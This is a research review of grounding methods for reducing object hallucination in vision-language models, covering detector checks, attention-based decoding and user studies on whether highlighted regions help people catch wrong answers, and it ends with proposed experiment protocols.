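The average hallucination rate fell from 13.9% to 13.5% in short captions and from 28.9% to 28.8% in long ones. FaithScore, which also covers attributes and relations, rose only from 88.0% to 88.4% in short captions.

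Llama-3 did improve. Its short captions contain about 10,000 object mentions per version, so the choice of images alone would shift the difference by only about one point either way. But results can also differ between runs of the same training, and Geigle and colleagues report only one result per version, so the improvement may not appear in a second run.

On POPE questions about objects outside MSCOCO's 80 kinds, adding referring expressions to the training raised average accuracy on adversarial questions from 61.6% to 65.4%, but lowered it on random questions from 78.3% to 72.7%. All four models changed in this way. You would expect this pattern if the training made models more inclined to answer "no", because they would reject more tempting absent objects but also miss more real ones. Reporting only the adversarial scores would make it seem that the training had reduced hallucination,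 so it makes sense to report the share of "yes" answers with any POPE score.

The study makes a large, reliable benefit unlikely for models of this size trained in this way, but it can't exclude a benefit from more training, as Geigle and colleagues acknowledge. Each model trained for two to four days on a single consumer graphics card, and the image encoder received images of only 224 by 224 pixels. Current models get far more grounding data and much higher-resolution images. The grounding examples also described only objects that were in the image, so the models got no practice at reporting that an object was missing.

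### Asking for boxes in the caption

Geigle and colleagues also asked the models trained on grounded captions to write boxes as they described the image. On Objects365, this lowered the average share of invented objects from 13.4% to 12.3%. On MSCOCO, the share rose for five of the eight versions and fell for three.

The boxes may not be responsible for the improvement on Objects365. The captions with boxes named about 14% fewer objects, so the models may simply have left out the doubtful ones. The models also learned to write grounded captions from Flickr30k Entities and ordinary short captions from MSCOCO, so asking for boxes may have changed the style of the caption too.

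A model can invent things even when it draws boxes. One model described a woman in a painting that has no woman in it, and drew a box for her. It also boxed a rhino and called it an elephant, and correctly boxed an apple but wrongly described it as peeled.

### Later gains that came mostly from learning to decline

The reported improvements are much larger for three later systems. In each, most of the improvement came with training the model to reject a question or say that it doesn't know.

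Wu, Zhang and colleagues (June 2025) added grounding to LLaVA-1.5 in *PostAlign*. Before answering, the model writes a location token, which a separate decoder turns into a mask and a box. If the object isn't in the image, the model writes a rejection token instead. They tested the model on HaloQuest, a benchmark that includes questions with a false premise, such as "What breed is the dog?" when there is no dog. The table gives the percentage of answers that people judged correct.

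| Version | False premise | Hard to see | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grounding | 2.0 | 23.5 | 2.5 |
| Masks | 6.5 | 30.1 | 7.4 |
| Boxes | 8.2 | 31.1 | 6.6 |
| Masks and boxes | 9.9 | 33.9 | 9.9 |
| Masks, boxes and rejection | 33.2 | 38.3 | 31.4 |

For false premises, masks and boxes account for 7.9 points of the 31.2-point improvement, and rejection accounts for the other 23.3. For things that are hard to see, masks and boxes account for 10.4 points of the 14.8-point improvement. These results are some evidence that regions help a model see, and stronger evidence that rejection helps it avoid accepting false premises.

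The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the regions, though. The rejection token came with training examples about absent objects, and Wu and colleagues didn't use the same examples to train a version that answers in plain words, such as "there is no dog". They also didn't test rejection without masks and boxes, or test masks and boxes in the wrong places.

They did test boxes written as text, which is closer to what Geigle and colleagues studied. Training on both box-writing and grounded captions raised POPE accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but training on box-writing alone lowered it in four of six comparisons. The complete system gained 3.3 to 6.4 points, but it also had the rejection token, which the text-box versions lacked.

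In *GroundSight* (September 2025), Chen, Chen and Hong describe a system that answers questions about photographs from smart glasses. It uses Grounding DINO to crop the relevant object, searches for similar images, and gives the results to Llama 3.2 Vision. They report that hallucination fell from 65.79% to 13.88%. The first three columns of numbers below are percentages of all 1,938 questions, and the last is the percentage of attempted answers that were wrong.

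| Version | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.2 | 12.0 | 65.8 | 75 |
| Crop and search | 17.8 | 16.9 | 65.4 | 79 |
| Crop, search and a description of the region | 25.6 | 3.8 | 70.6 | 73 |
| Fine-tuned to say "I don't know" | 11.8 | 69.1 | 19.1 | 62 |
| Final system | 9.0 | 77.1 | 13.9 | 61 |

The boxes had almost no effect on the share of wrong answers, and adding a description of the region increased it. Fine-tuning the model to decline greatly reduced that share, but also roughly halved the number of correct answers. The final system was still wrong in 61% of the cases where it answered. Chen and colleagues also use a score that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their final system scores −0.049, which is lower than the 0 a program would get by always writing "I don't know".

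"Hallucination" here means any wrong answer, even about something no photograph could confirm, such as an inventor's name. The original model also had no search results, so the comparison mixes the effect of the crop with that of the search. A better control would be to run the same search with the whole photograph and with a random crop.

FaithTwI, the zooming model trained on questions that still need the crop, scored 70.7 on HaloQuest, compared with 62.2 for CodeV. When Zhao and colleagues left out the unanswerable training questions, the score fell to 31.7, although that version could still zoom. A version trained without question selection or the bonus for not zooming scored 62.0, about the same as CodeV. They also trained a version without the zoom tool, which would be the most useful comparison here, but they report its accuracy only on visual search questions.

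The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. Removing the worked examples left FaithTwI's score on a corrected version of POPE unchanged at 93.6, but lowered its HaloQuest score from 70.7 to 34.2.

### Why the control needs wrong regions

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) shows that training on regions can improve answers even if the regions are useless. It examines two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to depend more on the regions people consider relevant. Both had greatly improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, so a model that has merely learned the usual answers does badly.

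Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with wrong regions. The table shows the percentage of correct test answers. The model without either method scored 40.1%.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant ones | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant ones | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random ones | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random ones that changed on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the extra training objective interfered with learning the usual answers, which helps on this dataset. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, both methods lowered accuracy. A simple penalty that pushed the model towards rejecting every answer, applied to just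 1% of the training data, reached 48.9% without using regions.

Training on relevant regions improved grounding somewhat. The models' correct answers depended on a relevant region more often, but still only 30% of the time for HINT and 20% for SCR. Grounding and accuracy can therefore improve together without one causing the other.

This result came from small models on a dataset where relying on learned habits lowers the score, so it doesn't prove that newer gains are spurious. But relying on learned habits also lowers scores on hallucination tests. When Wu and colleagues removed the image from the input, 89.2% of the hallucinations they had found in descriptions of 500 photographs remained. Any training that makes a model give the most likely answer less often could reduce such errors. None of the three later systems had a control trained on wrong regions, so we don't know how much of their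 gains depended on the regions being correct.

### Checking finished captions with a detector

A detector can check a caption without any change to the model. In September 2026, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a check on the idea that a detector should find a real object in the same place however you phrase the request. It works like this:

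1. A program finds the object words in the caption, using a fixed list of objects and synonyms.
2. The detector OWL-ViT searches for each object with four phrasings, such as "dog" and "a photo of dog".
3. The semantic score is the average confidence of the best box for each phrasing.
4. The spatial score multiplies three numbers: the share of phrasings whose boxes fall in the largest overlapping group, the average IoU within that group, and how clearly the best box beats the second-best.
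5. The final score is √(semantic × spatial). If it is below a threshold, the program removes the object from the caption.

Suppose the average confidence for "dog" is 0.50. Three of the four boxes overlap (0.75), their average IoU is 0.80, and the best boxes are only slightly ahead of the second-best (0.60). The spatial score is 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.36, and the final score is √(0.50 × 0.36), or about 0.42.

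On 500 MSCOCO images, this lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with an invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%. As a control, Ren and colleagues deleted the same number of objects at random, which lowered the share to 43.4%. So deleting any objects would account for about 6 points of the 16.6-point drop, and choosing which ones to delete accounted for the other 10.6. The agreement between boxes added little, since averaging the detector's confidence over the four phrasings lowered the share to 33.0% on its own.

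The check also removes claims about real objects. It removed 464 of 1,569 object claims, but only 373 were definitely invented and another 38 were unclear, so at least 53 of the removals were wrong.

For yes-or-no questions, the check adjusts the model's preference instead of overruling it. LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.1% on adversarial POPE questions but fell from 90.3% to 88.5% on random ones. On one adversarial set, a moderate setting corrected 240 answers and made 109 correct answers wrong. With the strongest setting, the system confirmed 72.1% of the objects that were present, down from 84.9%.

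The check adds only 0.37 seconds to the 2.36 seconds LLaVA takes per caption. But it looks for objects from a fixed list, and CHAIR also counts only objects from such a list, so the result is weak evidence about the many other things a caption might mention.

### Catching an invented object as the model writes it

*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) introduced verifier-guided decoding, which checks each object while the model is still writing. It uses attention instead of a detector. When the model completes an object word, a small classifier estimates the risk that the object is hallucinated, based on how much attention each head gives to the image and to the first input token, plus three measures of confidence. If the risk is too high, the program goes back to just before the word, blocks the word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue.

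For invented objects, 455 of LLaVA's attention heads give more attention to the first token and 569 give less, so averaging over all heads hides the signal. The classifier learns a separate weight for each head. For a randomly chosen pair of one invented and one real object, it gives the invented one a higher risk about 93.5% of the time. A score based only on the model's confidence does so about 70% of the time.

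Users set a threshold by choosing what share of real objects to keep on a calibration set. The table gives results on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, listing first the percentage of mentions that were invented, then the percentage of real objects that were covered.

| Model | Original | Keep 90% of real objects | Keep 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 / 51.0 | 4.4 / 50.8 | 2.8 / 38.2 |
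| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7.4 / 68.4 | 1.9 / 55.6 | 1.8 / 40.4 |
| Shikra-7B | 11.4 / 51.1 | 4.3 / 47.4 | 3.4 / 37.3 |

At the 90% setting, LLaVA lost almost no coverage, but Qwen2-VL lost nearly a fifth of the real objects it had covered. The 70% setting lowered Qwen2-VL's coverage by another 15 points but reduced invented objects by only 0.1 points. A builder has to choose the threshold separately for each model.

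The gains were smaller on NoCaps, which includes many objects that are not in MSCOCO. At the 90% setting, the share of LLaVA captions that mentioned an object known to be absent fell from 8.9% to 7.9%. The 70% setting lowered it to 5.0%, but CIDEr fell from 103.9 to 86.4. The classifier had learned from CHAIR labels on other images, so NoCaps may better show how it performs on unfamiliar photographs. The NoCaps captions were also much shorter, about 12 words instead of 100, so there were fewer hallucinations to remove.

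This method needs access to the model's attention, so it doesn't work with closed models. Writing a caption with it took 1.61 times as long. The method also gives the reader no region to look at, so it may make a caption more accurate without making it easier to check.

### What an object check misses

Both methods check only whether an object exists, so they would accept "a peeled apple" when the apple is unpeeled, or a caption that puts a red umbrella in the wrong person's hands. Adding the attribute to the detector's query may not help, since the detector can still return an unpeeled apple for the query "a peeled apple". General-purpose models can judge such details but locate them poorly, as the GAVEL tests of caption errors showed.

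Absent objects cause a different problem, because a detector's score ranks possible boxes and doesn't give the probability that an object is there. A low score could mean that there is no dog, or that the dog is small or partly hidden. No box can confirm a claim such as "there is no dog". Ren and colleagues also note a problem with repeated objects. If there are four dogs, each phrasing might lead the detector to a different one, and the real dogs would fail the agreement test.

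Deleting claims also cannot fix omissions and may add more. This matters in radiology reports, where a missing finding may be more harmful than an extra one.

### An experiment that would settle it for one model

Anyone who can fine-tune a model could test all three kinds of grounding with one set of training images:

1. Prepare captions, questions and answers with correct regions. Also prepare examples that ask about absent objects, where the right response is that the object isn't there.
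2. Make three versions of the training text: one without regions, one with correct regions, and one in which each phrase has the box of a different object in the same image.
3. Train each version with and without the examples about absent objects, which makes six models. Use the same images, answers and number of training steps for all of them, and repeat each training run at least three times.
4. Test every model on images from a collection it has not trained on. Ask for ordinary captions first. Then ask the models that learned to write regions for captions with regions.
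5. Measure invented objects and coverage in the captions, accuracy and the share of "yes" answers on yes-or-no questions, and the share of false premises that the model rejects. Have people check attributes and relations in a few hundred captions.
6. Run a detector on the ordinary captions and delete the claims it rejects. As a control, delete the same number at random.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
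|---|---|
| Correct regions or no regions, in ordinary captions | Whether training on grounding helps |
| Correct regions or wrong regions | Whether the regions have to be right |
| With or without examples about absent objects | Whether learning to decline helps |
| The same model with or without a request for regions | Whether writing regions helps |
| Detector deletions or random deletions | Whether the detector picks the right claims |

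Wrong regions may increase hallucination, so grounding should get credit only if captions hallucinate less with correct regions than with either wrong regions or none. The captions being compared should also name about the same number of objects, for example by having the prompt ask for five. Otherwise a model could score better just by writing less.

The number of captions matters because the effects may be small. If about 13% of object mentions are invented, 2,000 mentions per model give a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points either side of the difference between two models. Narrowing that to 1 point takes about 9,000 mentions per model. The interval doesn't include variation between training runs, so the runs need repeating.

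With a closed model, you can test only the request for regions and the detector. A useful control for the request is to ask for each object's general category in brackets, such as "dog (animal)", which interrupts the caption in the same places without requiring a location. Asking for the box before the object's name is also worthwhile, because the box can then influence the choice of word.

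## Measuring whether highlighted evidence helps people catch wrong answers

Even if grounding lowers a model's error rate, some wrong answers will still reach readers. Region citations should help people catch them, but a neat box can also make a wrong answer look well supported, and readers may then accept it without checking. Finding out which effect is stronger requires a study with people.

### What to measure, with a worked example

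A user study should report three results:

- Acceptance of right answers, which is the share of right answers that people accept.
- Rejection of wrong answers, which is the share of wrong answers that people reject. The remaining wrong answers are cases of over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong.
- Time per answer, reported separately for right and wrong answers.

Many papers combine the first two into one accuracy figure:

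total accuracy = p × acceptance of right answers + (1 − p) × rejection of wrong answers

Here p is the share of the model's answers that are right. Suppose that with highlights, people accept 95% of right answers instead of 80%, but reject only 40% of wrong ones instead of 60%.

| Model's answers that are right | Total accuracy without highlights | Total accuracy with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78% | 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5% |
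| 50% | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70% | 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 40 = 67.5% |

The same highlights would look very helpful in one study and slightly harmful in the other. Their net effect is zero when the model is right 57% of the time, the solution to 15p = 20(1 − p).

Even with the better model, the highlights may not be worth having. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and people accept 60 of those with highlights, compared with 40 without. They also reject only 45 right answers, compared with 180 without. Highlights therefore reduce total harm only if accepting a wrong answer does less than 6.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (135 / 20). Someone who accepted every answer without checking would judge 90% correctly, compared with 89.5% for readers with highlights.

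### PageGuide: highlights on web pages

The most encouraging result comes from *PAGEGUIDE* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which tested a browser extension with 92 students. The extension's model cites numbered elements of a web page, and when the user clicks a citation, the page scrolls to the element and highlights it. If the evidence is in a map, chart or photograph, another call to the model draws boxes and arrows on a screenshot.

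Each student checked eight answers, four with PageGuide's highlights and four with the highlights and references turned off. Some answers were right and some were wrong. Half the tasks were about finding something on one long page, and the other half about an agent's steps across several pages.

| Tasks | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Seconds without | Seconds with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65% | 77% | 73 | 67 |
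| Right answers | 71% | 86% | 82 | 71 |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 70% | 76 | 77 |
| Evidence in text | 67% | 81% | 70 | 70 |
| Visual evidence | 63% | 74% | 87 | 78 |
| One page | 53% | 62% | 77 | 75 |
| Several pages | 76% | 88% | 80 | 74 |

Students accepted more right answers and caught more wrong ones with the highlights, so the benefit doesn't depend on how often the model is right. Even with them, students accepted 30% of the wrong answers. The highlights saved 11 seconds on right answers but no time on wrong ones. This may be because students can confirm a right answer at once from the highlight, but may have to search the rest of the page for the real evidence before rejecting a wrong one.

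The times in the table are inconsistent. The overall average without highlights is 73 seconds, but the averages for right and wrong answers are both higher, at 82 and 76 seconds. Averaging any pair of subgroups gives about 79 seconds without highlights and 74 with them. Highlights therefore probably do save time, but only around 4 to 6 seconds.

Part of the benefit may come from having the evidence available rather than from highlighting it. In the tasks across several pages, PageGuide saved evidence from the pages the agent had visited, while students without it had to go back through the pages themselves. One student without PageGuide complained of not being able to see the information on the page. The tasks on a single page are a better test of highlighting. In those tasks, accuracy without highlights was close to guessing, and highlights raised it by 9 points. Students with highlights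 also selected text 1.2 times per task instead of 4.2, which suggests they spent less effort searching.

The results don't separate good highlights from bad ones, so they don't show whether students caught more errors when the highlight was in the wrong place. Both kinds probably occurred. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks, its evidence had an F1 of 0.65 on single pages and 0.49 across several pages.

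### CoExVQA: an answer read only from the box

*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoExVQA, a model designed so that its answer depends on the box it draws. It first predicts a heat map of the areas relevant to the question, then draws a box around the answer. The best version reads the answer from only the part of the page inside that box. This restriction lowers accuracy, and the model got only 34% of the answers right on DocVQA's scanned documents.

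Seventeen people took part in the user evaluation. In the first part, they saw six pages with the model's answer, heat map and box, and judged whether the answer was right. They accepted 88% of the right answers and rejected 91% of the wrong ones. In the second part, they saw six more pages without the model's answer and tried to answer the questions using the heat map and box. They succeeded 88% of the time on questions the model had answered correctly, and 15% of the time on those it had got wrong.

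These numbers don't show that the boxes helped, because nobody judged the answers without them. A question such as "What is the name of the University?" is easy to check by reading the page. The first part also had only two wrong answers, so the 91% is 31 of 34 judgments about those two. Participants agreed that they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong, and Indrehus and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations don't cause blind trust. But the study didn't measure whether participants double-checked, and they may not do what they said they would.

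The errors may have been easy to catch because their boxes were so bad. Across the DocVQA validation set, the box covered 70% of the correct region on average when the answer was right, but only 13% when it was wrong. In one case, the model answered "$1,000.00" and boxed an area with no readable text, so a reader could reject the answer at a glance. Errors are less visible with some other models, such as Qwen3-VL-32B, whose boxes on *DocAttriBench* were hardly worse when its answers were wrong.

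### HoT: highlights that made wrong answers more believable

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) found that highlights in text made people worse at catching wrong answers. Its method has a language model repeat the question with its key facts marked, then mark the same facts where they appear in the answer, so the user sees matching colours in both places. The researchers gave 63 students ten answers each to maths and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Some students saw the coloured version and others saw the same text without colours.

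The coloured highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. People accepted 84% of right answers, up from 79%, but rejected 55% of wrong ones, down from 72%. By the formula above, the highlights would improve total accuracy only if the model were right more than about 75% of the time.

The loss on wrong answers is also better established than the gain on right ones. Results varied greatly between students, and if the two groups were about the same size, the gain is smaller than its standard error. The loss is about 2.6 times its standard error. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly report the two results separately and warn that averaging them could mislead.

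A likely explanation is that the colours help only with the easier part of checking an answer. They show that a number came from the problem, but not that the model used it correctly. The model can copy every number correctly and still add two of them when it should multiply. A student in a hurry may take the matching colours as proof that the answer is right.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

Medical studies test people who are trained in the task and whose mistakes would matter in real work. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) asked 222 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays with written advice. Marks on some of the X-rays showed where the condition was.

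Marks raised the diagnostic accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66%. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not statistically significant, but the marks seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case. The marks had little effect on either group's confidence.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so it tested only whether physicians accepted right answers. A tool that led them to accept all advice would have looked ideal. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on advice even when it was incorrect.

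Another experiment, in 2022, included wrong advice. It involved 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and most still in training. The physicians first looked at each X-ray without advice, then received a diagnosis from what they believed was an AI tool with expert-level performance. Each physician received eight diagnoses, six right and two wrong. One group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the other saw an example X-ray of the same condition. The table gives the percentage of correct final diagnoses and the average time spent on the advice.

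| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with example images | Seconds with boxes | Seconds with example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes helped when the advice was right, and the small difference when it was wrong was not significant. That doesn't prove that boxes are harmless, because there were far fewer cases with wrong advice and the experiment may have missed a moderate effect. Whichever explanation they saw, physicians who received wrong advice reached the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time. (Some of the others may have rejected the advice and then made a different mistake, so the rest is not all over-reliance.)

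The researchers also measured how quickly physicians came to agree with the advice, which they describe as reliance without verification. Boxes sped up agreement with both right and wrong advice. Physicians didn't rate the advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so they seemed not to notice the boxes' influence.

The experiment has two limitations as a test of region citations. Radiologists drew the boxes, including those for wrong diagnoses, so a real model's boxes could be less convincing or misplaced. No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can show that boxes work differently from example images, but not that either is better than the diagnosis alone.

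### When a good explanation accompanies a wrong answer

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, did include people's performance without an explanation. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions:

- The model's suggested finding alone, such as "pneumonia"
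- The finding and a saliency map, which is a heat map of the areas that most influenced the model
- The finding and a written explanation
- The finding with both the map and the text

The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. This rating is separate from whether the suggested finding was right, because an explanation can accurately describe a cloudy area in the lower left lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

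Kayser and colleagues found no significant differences between the four conditions when averaging over all cases. They did find differences when they separated right suggestions from wrong ones, and better explanations from worse ones.

| Suggestion | Explanation | What tended to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | People accepted the suggestion |
| Right | Poor | The explanation made some people doubt a right suggestion |
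| Wrong | Poor | The explanation helped people notice the error |
| Wrong | Good | The explanation persuaded people to accept the error |

When the suggestion was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively good, people agreed with the suggestion 10.1 points more often than when they had no explanation. In one such case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led participants to agree.

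Text alone caused the most over-reliance. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy was 6.2 points lower with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points lower than with both. Text helped more when a right suggestion came with a poor explanation, but apparently only because people tended to agree with text whatever its quality.

The combination of map and text worked best when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong suggestions with poor ones. In those cases, it raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, though the paper gives the gain as 4.3 points elsewhere. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the correctness of the suggestion, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

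Participants' preferences were a poor guide to these results. On average, they ranked text first and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. The average decision took 36.0 seconds without an explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

These heat maps were coarser than the boxes in a grounded report because the model computed them from a 7-by-7 grid. Kayser and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of lung nodules in which maps of the suspected location did not improve performance. A map or box that is only roughly right may leave the difficult part of the judgment to the reader.

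### Hallucinations that people don't notice

How much a region can help also depends on what makes an error hard to catch. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, collected 4,470 judgments from 40 volunteers. Each volunteer saw photographs with short descriptions, many of which contained one wrong word, and had 15 seconds to find it. Five people judged each description. The researchers sorted the errors like this:

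- An error is obvious if at least four of the five people found it.
- An error is elusive if at most two found it, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds.
- The remaining errors are neutral.

The final dataset has 351 obvious and 219 elusive errors. For one photograph, everyone noticed that "cloudless" was wrong, but only one in five noticed that a boat was not made of wood. The median response time for the boat was 2.3 seconds, so most people apparently accepted the description without looking carefully.

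A box would probably help with some elusive errors more than others. If a description gets the colour of a tiny flag wrong, a box shows the reader where the flag is. People could already see the boat, and a box around it wouldn't show them what it was made of. A box might make them look again, or make the description seem more trustworthy. The volunteers saw no boxes, so we can't tell from these results which would happen.

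Training can also change how noticeable a model's errors are. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B by reinforcement learning with a reward for accuracy. They then trained another version with an extra penalty for errors that people tend to miss. The penalty for a wrong answer is weighted by 1 − a, where a is the share of people who judged that item correctly. The weight is 0.8 if 20% of people did and 0 if everyone did.

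Ten people then judged 100 hallucinated sentences from each version without knowing which version had written them.

| Version | Benchmark accuracy | Hallucinations people detected | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.7% | 70.0% | 12.4 |
| Trained for accuracy | 77.3% | 60.0% | 13.2 |
| Trained with the extra penalty | 79.0% | 77.2% | 11.8 |

Training for accuracy left fewer errors, but people missed a larger share of those that remained. Readers may still be better off overall. If the benchmark accuracy applied to the sentences people judged, undetected errors would fall from 11.8% of all output (39.3% × 30%) to 9.1% after training for accuracy, and to 4.8% with the extra penalty. This estimate is rough because the benchmark and the descriptions are different tasks.

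The detection rates cover only hallucinated sentences, so they don't show how often people would have rejected true ones. Someone who rejected every sentence would have scored 100%. The results are still a good reason to repeat user studies after a model improves, because a checking process that worked well for an older model may catch a smaller share of a newer model's mistakes.

### When the user can't see the image

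A box is of no direct use to a blind person who asks a phone what is in a photograph, or to anyone else who can't see the image. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tested a different kind of help. Participants saw a question, a model's answer and its written explanation, but not the image, and had to decide whether the answer was right. Some also saw a score for the quality of the explanation, based on two measures:

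- Visual fidelity. One model turns the details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model checks them against the image. The score is the share of details it confirms.
- Contrastiveness. This measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives.

In one example, the model answers "noon" to a question about the time of day in a photograph. Its explanation mentions a clock but never gives the time, and it claims the shadows suggest a high sun. The explanation gets 0.50 for visual fidelity and 0.57 for contrastiveness, partly because it would also fit "afternoon". Multiplying the two gives 0.29, which is a sign that the user should be careful.

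On questions about everyday photographs, showing this product raised accuracy by 11.1 points and lowered over-reliance by 15.4 points compared with showing the explanation alone. It also outperformed a random score, so people weren't just becoming more cautious because they saw a number. Changing the label on the score made almost no difference.

He and colleagues excluded "unsure" responses when they calculated accuracy. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a product that makes many users unsure could look accurate by this measure. The participants also came from a general recruitment site, so blind users, who have more experience relying on such descriptions, might respond differently.

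The same idea could help people who do see the image. A second model could check whether the cited region supports the answer and warn the reader if it doesn't. However, readers might rely too much on the warning system, and would need to know that an answer can be wrong even without a warning.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies made different comparisons. PageGuide compared highlights with no highlights, the 2022 X-ray experiment compared boxes with example images, and CoExVQA didn't compare its boxes with anything. But four differences between the studies probably also affected how people responded.

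Whether highlights help depends partly on the task. They should help most when evidence is hard to find but easy to judge, such as a closing time in a crowded timetable. PageGuide's tasks on long pages were mostly of this kind. In the HoT study, the question was short and fully visible, and the difficulty was in the reasoning. Highlights could do little to help with that, but they could still make the answer look more carefully prepared. Diagnosis from an X-ray requires both finding and judging evidence, so a box may help a physician notice a fracture but not help them tell pneumonia from another cause of cloudiness.

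The effect also depends on expertise. Gaube and colleagues found a significant benefit only for physicians who were not radiologists. In the 2022 experiment, boxes helped non-radiologists more than example images did when the tool reported high confidence in right advice, and helped radiologists more when it reported low confidence. Perhaps non-radiologists gave more weight to the stated confidence, while radiologists needed a reason to accept low-confidence advice. Results from students therefore can't replace a test with the professionals who will use a product.

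Better regions do not always help people catch wrong answers, because a region helps only if it looks worse when the answer is wrong. CoExVQA's misplaced boxes exposed its mistakes, but in the study by Kayser and colleagues, good explanations hid mistakes. If a developer improves a model's boxes without improving its answers, more wrong answers may come with a plausible box, and over-reliance could increase. Misplaced boxes on right answers can also lead readers to reject something true, as with the contract prices in *CiteVQA*.

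Finally, it matters how much of the image the reader can see. With the full photograph, a reader can see that a boxed OPEN notice is on the door of the shop next to the bakery. If a product shows only an enlarged crop of the notice, the reader can't tell which door it is on. A reader with no image has to depend on the explanation, or on a separate check of it. It seems safest to draw the box on the full image and offer an enlarged view for small details.

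### A study protocol

None of these studies showed people the same answers with the right region, a wrong region and no region. A builder could do so with the following protocol:

1. Collect real answers and regions from the model, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Invented errors may be easier to spot than the model's own. Have two experts label each answer as right or wrong and each region as supporting the answer or not.
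2. Include all four combinations in the table below. The last one will probably be the rarest and is the most important, so collect enough examples of it to analyse separately.
3. Show each answer in one of three ways: alone, with the model's region, or with a box of the same size on another object. Always show the full image, and rotate the versions so that each person sees an answer only once but every version gets the same number of judgments.
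4. Recruit the people who will use the product. Tell them that some answers are wrong, but not how many, and pay a bonus for correct judgments. Don't give feedback during the study.
5. Ask people to accept the answer, reject it or choose "can't tell". If they reject it, ask for the right answer. This separates people who found the error from those who were merely suspicious.
6. Record the time for each judgment, and whether the person enlarged or moved the image. Use a time limit only if users would face one in practice.
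7. Ask which version people prefer only after they have finished, and don't use the preference as evidence that a version works.

| Answer | Region | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Supports it | "The bakery is called Rossi", with a box on its sign | Accept |
| Right | Doesn't support it | "The bakery is called Rossi", with a box on the pavement | Accept |
| Wrong | Exposes the error | "The bakery is called Bianchi", with a box on a sign that reads ROSSI | Reject |
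| Wrong | Seems to support it | "The bakery is open", with a box on the OPEN notice next door | Reject |

The number of wrong answers determines how large the study has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection rate from 60% to 70%, the study needs about 350 independent judgments of wrong answers per version. But judgments by the same person tend to be similar. If each person judges ten wrong answers per version and those judgments have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgments, or about 670 per version from 67 people. If each person also judges ten right answers per version, that makes 60 answers across three versions, which may need two sessions.

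A logistic mixed-effects model can account for differences in how careful people are and how hard the answers are to check. The results should show acceptance of right answers, rejection of wrong ones, "can't tell" responses and response times separately for each version. If boxes on the wrong object raise acceptance as much as the model's own regions do, people are responding to the presence of a box rather than to what it shows.

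Evaluators can then use the formula for total accuracy to apply the results to the product's actual share of right answers, and compare the resulting accuracy with that of accepting every answer. People may check less carefully when errors are rare, so a smaller second study should use the product's real error rate. Before either study starts, evaluators should decide how large a fall in the share of wrong answers people reject would be unacceptable. For a shopping assistant, a small fall may be acceptable in exchange for faster checking, but for radiology reports it may be a reason not to show the boxes.
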